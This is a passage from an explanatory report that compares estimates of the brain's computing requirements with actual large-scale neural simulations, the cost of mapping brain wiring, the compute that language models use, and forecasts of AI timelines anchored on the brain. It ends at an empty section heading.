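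Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered only emulation. A forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the roadmap, treats the required level of detail as random and centres it on detailed electrophysiology, based on the workshop's consensus. That level requires roughly 10^22 FLOP/s. The model uses a variance of one level. Neighbouring levels differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so a disagreement of one level changes the estimate more than any dispute about synapse counts and firing rates.

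Carlsmith reached a much lower figure for a different question. He thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match human abilities with suitable software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed below 10%. For one type of brain model, his median is also about 10^15. He warns against reading 10^15 as the brain's true equivalent in FLOP/s. Showing that an amount is enough is easier than showing that it is necessary, and a better program might need much less.

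Carlsmith names 33 outside experts he spoke to, 25 of them in neuroscience and the others in fields such as physics and economics. He chose people who had relevant expertise and were willing to talk, and found some of them through recommendations or professional connections, so they were not a representative sample. He thinks this plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Sandberg, Drexler and Hanson were among the 33, so his conclusions are not independent of the earlier literature. He also says that neuroscience has no consensus on the question.

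Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and the workshop's estimate of 10^22 differ by seven orders of magnitude, but they could both be right because they are for different tasks. A system could match a person's abilities with 10^15 FLOP/s even if a faithful copy of that person's neurons took 10^22.

### Recent figures

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 give numbers that look new, but none includes a new measurement of how much detail a model of the human brain needs.

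Zanichelli and colleagues come closest to offering new evidence, because they recalculated the computing requirements operation by operation. For the mouse, they allow 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same allowance for 86 billion human neurons would give 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is too little for a program that updates every synapse at every step, since a neuron with only 1,000 synapses would need ten million synapse updates a second. They expect time-based emulation of a human brain to need a very large cluster, but not one more powerful than xAI's Colossus, whose theoretical peak they put at over 10^20 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers. Their calculation narrows the estimates for two particular models, but for the wider question of which model is right, they repeat the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30.

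Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The calculation is a familiar one:

86 billion neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike × 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second

The firing rate is the highest a neuron could reach if it fired again as soon as it recovered from the last spike. Real neurons average about one spike a second, which lowers the result to between 8.6 × 10^13 and 8.6 × 10^14, well within the range Carlsmith got from synapses and spikes. Using a peak rate as an average also inflated Kurzweil's figure, though by less.

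Ma and Guo also give a maximum of 6.24 × 10^18, which they derive from how much information the brain could store. They assume that the brain can use differences in the timing of a neuron's state as small as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Spikes last about a millisecond, and no known process in a neuron is nearly as precise as the Planck time. Even with the same time resolution, their more conservative storage figure would lower the estimate to about 7 × 10^15.

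They support their estimate with Landauer's principle. If the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and erases 128 bits for each operation, the minimum power is 2.37 watts, which is 79% of the 3 watts they allow for computing and communication. They take this high efficiency as a sign that the estimate is reasonable. But the 79% is calculated from the estimate itself, and any smaller estimate would also fall within the limit. Such high efficiency is also hard to reconcile with the fact that each spike uses more than a billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

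Two papers from 2026 use a brain figure as a unit of measurement. Sharma adopts 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, and describes it as a rough yardstick. He explains that counting only spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and that including processing in dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the figure. He cites the 2008 roadmap for this range, but the roadmap's own range goes thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Sharma calculates that all of humanity's energy supply could power 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains. The same computing power would run only 2,000 brains emulated at the electrophysiology level.

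Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, takes 10^15 directly from Carlsmith. He suggests that 10^13 or 10^14 might be enough for a mind, because much of the brain controls the body or processes the senses, and people born with only one hemisphere can live normal lives. This argument concerns which parts of the brain a mind needs. It adds no evidence about how much computing those parts do, and it would not lower the requirement for emulating a particular person's whole brain.

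Repetition can make a figure look better established than it is. Carlsmith and Shiller both give 10^15, and Sharma gives 10^15 to 10^17, but only Carlsmith investigated the question, while Shiller and Sharma adopted conventional figures. The roadmap's figures can mislead in the same way, because AI Impacts' collection and the 2025 report on brain emulation repeat them.

### The main estimates compared

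The right figure for comparing a computer network with a brain depends on whether the claim is about matching the brain's functions or emulating it. For a functional match, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central figure, though it could be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction. Emulation might also need only 10^15 if the program is event-driven and its neurons are very simple, but the roadmap's 10^18 is a safer figure for spiking models, and its 10^22 is closer to what people who had thought about emulation expected. The table gives each estimate in the unit its source used, either operations per second or FLOP/s.

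| Author | Year | Method | Figure | Reading of "enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1989 | Energy of nerve impulses, checked against synapses and the retina | 10^13 to 10^16 | Raw operations |
| Kurzweil | 1990s | Synapse count at 200 computations a second | 2 × 10^16 | Functional match |
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | Functional match with efficient programs |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Synapse count at 100 signals a second | 10^17 | Functional match, upper bound |
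| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Spiking neural network | 10^18 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Electrophysiology | 10^22 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Metabolome | 10^25 | Emulation |
| Dettmers | 2015 | Neuron compared to a small artificial network | About 10^21 | Functional match |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Synapses, spikes and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | Functional match |
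| Carlsmith | 2020 | Judgement after weighing four methods | 10^15 more likely than not enough | Functional match |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2025 | Operation counts for two time-based models | Within a cluster of about 10^20 | Emulation without long-term learning |
| Ma and Guo | 2025 | Neurons at their maximum firing rate | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 | Raw operations |
| Ma and Guo | 2025 | Storage at Planck-time resolution | 6.24 × 10^18 | Raw operations, maximum |
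| Sharma | 2026 | Convention based on earlier work | 10^16 | Yardstick only |
| Shiller | 2026 | Convention taken from Carlsmith | 10^15 | Functional match |

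## What brain simulations have needed in practice

Most of the estimates discussed so far are calculations about programs that nobody had run. Since 2005, several groups have run very large networks of simulated neurons on computers of known speed and memory. They used some of the simplest neuron models available, so most of these runs measure the low end of what an emulation might need. Memory has usually been the first resource to run out.

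### One second in 50 days

The first simulation the size of a human brain used a small cluster of 27 processors, each running at 3 gigahertz. Izhikevich, the mathematician who devised the two-equation neuron model, finished it on 27 October 2005. It had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. His statement, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes the network as 300 by 300 millimetres of cortex plus parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, so the program ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

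The cluster can't have stored the network in memory. Even at one byte per synapse, 10^15 synapses need a petabyte (a million gigabytes), or about 37,000 gigabytes per processor. A cluster of the same period described on Grantome, a database of research grants, had one gigabyte per processor. Izhikevich's program must therefore have computed the connections from a rule whenever it needed them.

A simulation can generate its connections from a short rule, instead of storing them, only if the synapses never change. acamedia.info's *large brain simulations* describes the brain-sized network as a simpler version of an existing model, with the same anatomy but no plasticity, the changes in synapse strength through which brains learn. A program that includes learning needs a stored record of what has happened to each synapse. An emulation of a particular person needs one too, because no short rule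 would generate the connections that person has acquired over a lifetime.

The run still gives a rough measure of the arithmetic required. Twenty-seven processors at 3 billion cycles a second complete 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in 50 days. Running the same program in real time would take that many cycles every second, which is fairly close to the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a spiking network. The comparison is loose, because a processor can do more or less than one operation per cycle and the program presumably used some of the cycles to regenerate connections.

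### IBM's models of the cortex

A group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha built a simulator that stored every synapse and let it learn. In *FAQs and Summary*, Modha (2007) calculated what this would require for a network the size of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and about 448 billion synapses, assuming that each neuron fires once a second.

Synapses accounted for most of the memory, messages and arithmetic. They had to fit in the computer's main memory, because fetching them from disk would have been far too slow. IBM's Blue Gene/L had 8 terabytes, which left about 16 bytes for each synapse. Each spike had to reach about 8,000 other neurons, which made 448 billion messages a second, and the machine's links could carry them only if each was no more than 66 bytes. The program updated a synapse whenever the neuron on either side of it fired, for a total of 896 billion updates a second.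 Updating every neuron once a millisecond added only 55 billion updates a second.

The rat-sized network ran on 32,768 processors and took nine seconds to simulate one second at that firing rate. In 2009 the group moved to Dawn, a newer Blue Gene with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and reported that this effectively filled the machine's memory. Each neuron was a single compartment, but the synapses could change strength through learning and had four types of channel.

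Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, wrote that the largest run was about 4.5% the size of the human cortex. He described it as 83 times slower than real time in one place and 100 to 1,000 times slower in another. The simulator's speed depends on how active the network is, which may explain the difference.

In 2007 Modha also scaled up from the rat to estimate that simulating the whole human cortex would take 36.8 petaflops (3.68 × 10^16 FLOP/s) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. At that speed, each second of activity would still have taken about nine seconds to simulate, so real time would have needed roughly 330 petaflops. By 2009 his estimate for real time was more than 1,000 petaflops, with 4 petabytes of memory. The newer model needed more arithmetic because its time steps were a tenth as long, but it had about as many synapses per neuron to store. He also estimated in 2007 that the machine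 would have to move about 2 petabytes of messages a second, although his own inputs (22 billion neurons, 8,000 synapses each, one spike a second and 66 bytes per message) give nearly 12.

In 2012, IBM simulated more neurons than the human brain has. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on the supercomputer Sequoia, using 1.5 petabytes of memory. The program ran 1,542 times slower than real time, and each run covered half a second. But the neurons were those of a planned IBM chip and had only about 260 synapses each, while a typical brain neuron has thousands. Wong and colleagues stated that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

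### The K computer and the cost of scattered connections

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network designed to be hard to store. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) gave the network's size as 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, 2,400 times slower than real time. The team connected the neurons at random because it was testing the software and the machine, and did not expect to learn anything about the brain.

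Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, later reported a slightly larger maximum of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on the same machine, the K computer. Their integrate-and-fire neurons fired 4.5 times a second on average. They chose the K computer because no other computer available to them had enough memory for all the synapses.

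The simulation on the K computer used far more memory per synapse than IBM's on Dawn. Dividing the K computer's 1.3 petabytes by 11.1 trillion synapses gives about 117 bytes each, compared with 16 on Dawn. RIKEN said each synapse that could learn took 24 bytes, so most of the memory must have held something else.

Keeping track of which neurons connect to which took up much of the memory. When a neuron fires, every processor must check whether it stores any of the receiving neurons, so it keeps a list of local targets for each sending neuron. With thousands of targets scattered at random over tens of thousands of processors, nearly all these lists have one entry or none, and each list with an entry takes up extra memory. IBM's network had a regular, modular structure, so its program could store the connections much more compactly.

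Kunkel and colleagues redesigned the lists for the case of a single entry. On the largest runs, this cut the memory needed for the same network to less than a third. At one machine size, the new program could hold 510 million neurons, up from 100 million. It also ran faster while making exactly the same updates to neurons and synapses, which the team took as a sign that the processors had been spending much of their time fetching data from memory. Kunkel told the trade publication R&D World that a later redesign, which the team had intended for future machines, also made simulations faster on existing ones.

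The K computer's speed confirms that arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. According to *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, its peak was 11.3 petaflops, so it could have carried out 2.7 × 10^19 operations in the 40 minutes it took to simulate one second. At 4.5 spikes a second, 10.4 trillion synapses receive about 4.7 × 10^13 spikes in a simulated second. The machine therefore had time for almost 600,000 operations per arriving spike, while even Carlsmith's high estimate is only 100. Updating the neurons would have taken very few of the remaining operations.

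Exchanging spikes also became harder as the machine grew. Simulated signals took 1.5 milliseconds to cross a synapse, so the processors could store their spikes and exchange them once every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time. Every processor received data from all the others, and each needed up to about 330 megabytes of memory just for incoming messages. To run in real time, the machine would have had to complete about 670 of these exchanges a second.

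Real brains are easier to divide among processors than a random network, because many of their connections are local. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* points out that a program can use this structure to limit how many processors have to communicate. The K computer later ran a human-scale model of the cerebellum, with one tile of tissue assigned to each processor. The cerebellum's many granule cells have only a handful of inputs each, so the number and layout of the synapses matter more than the number of neurons.

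| Run | Neurons | Synapses | What the model tracks | Memory | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | Simple spiking neurons, fixed synapses | Too little to store the synapses | 4.3 million |
| IBM, rat-sized, 2007 | 55 million | 448 billion | Simple spiking neurons, learning synapses | 8 terabytes | 9 at one spike a second |
| IBM, Dawn, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Simple spiking neurons, learning synapses with four channel types | 144 terabytes | 83 to 1,000 |
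| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Neurons of a planned chip | 1.5 petabytes | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire neurons, some learning synapses | About 1 petabyte | 2,400 |

### More detailed neurons and larger machines

A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku modeled each neuron in far more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, told the technology news site GeekWire that each neuron was represented as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The run used more than 158,000 computing nodes and took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Arkhipov said that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

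Although more detail requires more arithmetic, arithmetic alone probably doesn't explain why this run was slower than a real mouse brain. IBM's mouse-sized network had 16 million neurons. If each neuron had 300 compartments, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations took 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, the network would need about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, little more than 1% of Fugaku's speed. This estimate leaves out the synapses and the current flowing between compartments, but they would have to multiply the total about two thousandfold to account for the slowdown.

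A simulation the size of the human cortex is now feasible if it uses much simpler neurons. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team led by Markus Diesmann, who also led the K computer project, showed that a spiking network could be scaled up to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER, a German supercomputer that entered service in 2025. The full simulation, which is meant to combine existing models of smaller brain regions, was still in preparation. Modha had forecast in 2009 that a human-scale simulation in near real time might be possible by 2019.

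JUPITER gets most of its speed from graphics chips, and even setting up a network on thousands of them is difficult. An early version of one program for doing this had to copy the connections from the ordinary processors' memory to the graphics chips' memory. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a method in which each process builds its own part of the connections and prepares the records it will need to exchange spikes.

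Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. This fits the runs on Dawn and the K computer. Processing power still affects how fast a simulation runs once it fits in memory, especially if its neurons are detailed. But a computer without enough memory to hold the synapses can't run a learning network of that size at any useful speed.

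### Whether any of these was an emulation

None of these networks was a copy of an actual brain. The network on the K computer was wired at random, and the wiring of Izhikevich's must have come from a rule. In 2009 the IBM group took much of its wiring from a statistical map of the cat's cortex, which gives the typical number of connections between types of neuron but not which individual neurons are connected. A network built this way may resemble a cat's cortex in general, but it contains nothing that any particular cat has learned.

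Some of the networks behaved like brain tissue in certain respects. Izhikevich saw alpha and gamma rhythms, which electrodes also record in living brains. The IBM group saw activity spread through its network much as it does in experiments, and the network alternated between active and quiet periods as in sleep. These results suggest that the neuron models and the overall anatomy were reasonable. But if statistical wiring can produce these patterns, finding them in a simulation is no evidence that it has the right connections.

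When asked in 2007 whether the rat-sized network was a rat brain, Modha answered "No", and in 2009 he wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. With faster computers, his group could have run the same network sooner or made it larger, but they still would not have known how to connect it.

### The worm with 302 neurons

Computing power is no obstacle to emulating the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but a lack of data has held the work back. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring in 1986, after tracing the neurons through thousands of electron microscope images.

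Simulating the worm takes very little computing. Running its 302 neurons in real time takes about 4 million operations a second with Izhikevich's neuron model and about 360 million with the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model. Moravec estimated that personal computers around 2000 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second, which is enough for either model.

There is still no agreed emulation of *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body. The best of these models can crawl, but they can't learn as real worms do because their synapses are fixed, and none reproduces an individual worm.

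A wiring map shows where the synapses are but gives little information about what they do. Electron microscopy records shapes, which reveal very little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors the receiving cell has. These help determine how strong a synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits. The images also don't show which ion channels a neuron has, so the modeller has to guess how the cell responds to its inputs. This matters a great deal in the worm C. elegans, because many of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and a standard spiking model doesn't describe them well.

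In principle, researchers could work out the missing numbers by recording the neurons' activity and adjusting the model until it matches. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that several sets of numbers often fit the same recordings. To tell these sets apart, researchers have to interfere with the circuit, for example by using light to switch on one neuron at a time and measuring how the others respond. Several groups have proposed doing this for the worm's entire nervous system. Even then, the field has no standard test of whether a model is faithful enough to count as an emulation.

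The lack of a worm emulation doesn't prove that emulation is impossible or even especially hard. It may be partly because few people have tried, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The fruit fly models have also been more successful. But hardware doesn't explain the lack of a worm emulation, because the computers needed for one have been cheap for more than 25 years.

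### Wiring maps and the work of scanning a human brain

To map a brain's wiring, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain, so researchers have to record any neural activity in the living animal beforehand. Datasets with both wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare.

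Zanichelli and colleagues describe rapid progress in mapping the brains of small animals. Researchers have completed several maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. They have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish. Software has traced the neurons in those images, but people are still checking the results. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

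No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. The best-known human sample is a piece of cortex of about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

A rough calculation shows how much work a whole human brain would be. Telling synapses apart reliably takes a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At that resolution one cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a brain of 1.5 litres contains 1.5 × 10^21. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with many beams at once, record about 100 to 200 million voxels a second:

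1.5 × 10^21 voxels ÷ 2 × 10^8 voxels per second = 7.5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 240,000 years

At the lower speed, one microscope would take about 480,000 years to image a human brain. At the higher speed, a laboratory with 20 microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years but would need at least 12,000 years for a human brain. Stored at one byte per voxel, the images of the human brain would fill 1.5 million petabytes, about a million times the memory of the K computer.

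Expansion microscopy might eventually be faster than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to many times its size, so that an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. Labels attached to particular proteins survive the swelling, so the images can also show some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. The most advanced version has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, which is slower than electron microscopy. At that rate, one microscope would take about 1.1 million years to image a human brain. Existing optics can record 56 times as fast, but not yet at fine enough resolution. If engineers solved that, about 20,000 microscopes could image the brain in a year.

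Checking the traced neurons could take even more work than the imaging. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. Even at the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Better software could greatly reduce the checking, as it already has for small animals, but it would not speed up the slicing and imaging.

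### The data available in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the worm's nervous system was the only one that anyone had mapped completely, and that was still true in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008, compared with several thousand now. Even with unlimited computing power, a programmer in 1999 could not have emulated a human brain, because nobody had the necessary data.

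A programmer could instead have written something like Izhikevich's network, which required only general anatomical statistics and a rule for generating connections. Such a program would have produced brain-like rhythms, but it would have had no memories or skills, so it would not have met the standard for emulation or for a functional match.

The lack of wiring maps doesn't count against Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's claims, because matching the brain's function doesn't require one. The simulations also don't show how much hardware a functional match would need, since none of the simulated networks could do a person's work.

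## What AI systems show about the hardware needed

AI systems already do some of the work that the simulated networks could not. They don't copy the brain's wiring or spikes, so the computing power they use doesn't show how much an emulation would need. But it is relevant to matching what the brain can do, because if a program does a task as well as a person, the computing power it uses is enough for that task.

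### Counting a language model's operations

A language model handles text in word-pieces, called tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. To choose the next one, it passes numbers through a network of weighted connections. The weights are the model's parameters. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the program adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given word-piece, so only these active parameters count:

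operations per second = 2 × active parameters × word-pieces per second

A model with 49 billion active parameters that writes 50 word-pieces a second therefore uses:

2 × 49 billion × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is half the bottom of the range Carlsmith estimated from synapses and spikes, and 1/200 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is more likely than not to be enough. The model also produces text about 15 times as fast as people talk, so at speaking pace it would need only about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

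Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) guesses from the design of an open model, Qwen3, that the best systems have about 100 billion active parameters and the fast, cheaper ones about 30 billion. At 50 word-pieces a second, the best systems would use 10^13 FLOP/s and the cheaper ones 3 × 10^12. If the guess is ten times too low, the best systems use 10^14 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

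The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each word-piece with earlier ones. Attention adds a good deal of computation when the text is long. The model must also process the text it reads, in addition to the text it writes. Reading a document of 10,000 word-pieces takes the 49-billion-parameter model about 10^15 operations, as many as a brain performs in one second by Carlsmith's central figure.

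### Why the comparison is loose

The strongest systems of late 2026 can hold a conversation, write working software and solve mathematics problems that most people can't. They are less dependable on long, open-ended jobs, and people often have to step in. A model that works with text also doesn't have to keep a body upright. The number of operations these systems perform therefore shows how much computing is enough for some human tasks, but a system with all of a person's abilities might need much more.

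Operations per second also don't measure how much work a system does. *More than MACs* (2025) makes this point about energy. An NVIDIA H100 chip draws hundreds of watts and a brain about 20, but a fair comparison must also account for how much work each does.

The same is true of arithmetic. If a person takes ten minutes to solve a problem, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 6 × 10^17 operations in that time. If the 49-billion-parameter model writes 20,000 word-pieces of working to reach the same answer, it uses 2 × 10^15 operations, about 300 times fewer. But if only one in a thousand of its attempts is right, it needs about 2 × 10^18 operations per correct answer, roughly three times as many as the person. The person's brain was also handling sight, hearing and balance during those ten minutes, and nobody knows what share of its computing went to the problem.

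Models with about a thousandth as many active parameters as the brain has synapses already match people at some tasks. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that human-level intelligence may need far more parameters, 10^15 or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21, because the brain has roughly 10^14 synapses and real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. A model with 10^15 active parameters would use 10^17 FLOP/s at 50 word-pieces a second. These estimates are too high for the tasks at which models already match people, but they could still be right for abilities the models lack.

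### Whether one graphics card could be enough

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that 10^14 FLOP/s would be ample for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, set a higher standard, requiring the system to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He put a 75% chance on a single gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, being able to run such a system at human speed, assuming researchers already knew how to build it and had spent a few years making it efficient.

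He started from Carlsmith's synapse count and lowered the inputs. He thought 10^14 synapses much more likely than 10^15, and allowed one operation per arriving spike where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. This gave at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do. He then divided this by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could program them directly on a chip without simulating neurons. He said he had no justification for the size of this factor.

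Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Rough imitations of it ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, while a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC. This is good evidence that a faithful copy can need far more computing than one that only plays the same games. But even the rough imitations needed a processor with about eight times the console's clock speed, so the example doesn't show that a program can imitate a machine using less computing power than the original.

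Other people's estimates were much higher. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They were only 80% confident that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that, so the brain estimate did little to narrow their answer. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043. If that and other earlier steps succeeded, they gave only a 16% chance that the system would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

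A commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted his count of about 10^14 arriving spikes a second but objected that a graphics card could not process them at its advertised speed. The card reaches that speed on dense networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The brain is sparse: each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. A program that treats it as dense has to represent the missing connections as zeros and still multiply by them. The commenter estimated that this would require updating 10^15 connections 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

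The commenter also thought the card would spend most of its time waiting for memory. If each operation needs one byte, 10^14 operations a second need 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12 bytes a second, so emulating one brain would take 100 cards.

Memory bandwidth also limits language models. The programmer Simon Willison explains that a chip can process all the word-pieces of a question together, so its speed at this stage depends on how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one word-piece at a time, and its speed depends on memory bandwidth. At one byte per parameter, the 49-billion-parameter model would have to fetch about 2.5 × 10^12 bytes a second to write 50 word-pieces a second. That is more than twice what the RTX 4090 can fetch, although the arithmetic would use only 6% of the card's speed.

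Byrnes replied that a program wouldn't need to store every synapse. He had estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes because of people such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the card's memory, and even if it did, the card could read it only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his 75% anyway, partly because most memories are inactive at any moment.

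The commenter answered that compact storage requires extra computing, because a compressed network uses all its parameters for every answer, while a larger, sparser one can use only the few it needs. Byrnes doubted that the brain gains much this way. He estimated that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, needs about a tenth as many operations for one "thought" as the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds. But his figure for GPT-3, 3 × 10^11 operations, covers only the pass that produces a word-piece. He meant to include the pass used to learn from it, which would roughly triple the total. By the commenter's own figures, GPT-3 and the language areas use about the same number of operations.

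An emulation has to keep the brain's sparse connections, so the commenter's objection fully applies to it. A functional match can avoid the problem if someone finds a design that suits the chips, as the designers of language models did.

### Training and running

These figures are for running a finished model. Training, in which a program adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions improve, takes far more computing. For a person, the nearest equivalent is everything the brain computes while growing up and learning:

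10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

Here FLOP means a total number of operations, while FLOP/s means operations per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word-pieces, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a third of a lifetime of brain computation. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 lifetimes, for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Both totals fall within the uncertainty about the brain, since Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put one lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

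Training takes far more computing relative to running in AI systems than in people. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with AI, for which Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested the ratio might be several hundred million. For Llama 3.1 405B, writing 50 word-pieces a second for a year takes about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and training took about 30,000 times as much. That ratio is well below Karnofsky's figure but about 1,500 times the ratio for a person.

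Part of the difference comes from how much text the models train on. The commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that GPT-3 trained on almost a thousand times as much language as a person takes in. The lifetime figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain people are born with.

A 1990s network fast enough to run an AI system might still have been far too slow to train one. At Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second, training GPT-3 would take about 100 years, even if each operation took one instruction and the machines could share the work perfectly. This problem wouldn't apply to a program that people designed by hand, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1998.

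### Forecasting AI from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she guessed that running such a system would take about ten times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. She then estimated in several ways how much computing it would take to train one. The lowest estimate started from the computing in one human lifetime, and the highest used the computing of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. For the estimates in between, she based the model's size on the brain estimate and extrapolated how much data it would need. She projected when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was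 around 2050.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that an AI would use computing differently from a brain, so the amount a brain uses doesn't tell you when AI will arrive. He compared the method to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computing AI needs depends on what its programmers know, which changes over time. He also pointed out that Moravec's reasoning in 1988 had led to a forecast of 2010. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report was meant to put bounds on the date, and was still useful for that even if it couldn't pinpoint the year.

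Llama 3.1 405B, later trained with 38 lifetimes' worth of computing, still could not do everything a person can. Reaching the lifetime figure therefore did not bring a functional match, which supports Yudkowsky on one point. Cotra had given that figure little weight for a similar reason. But developers have progressed largely by training larger models on more data, so the supply of computing does affect the date of a functional match, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much is needed.

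### Moravec and Hanson on what held AI back

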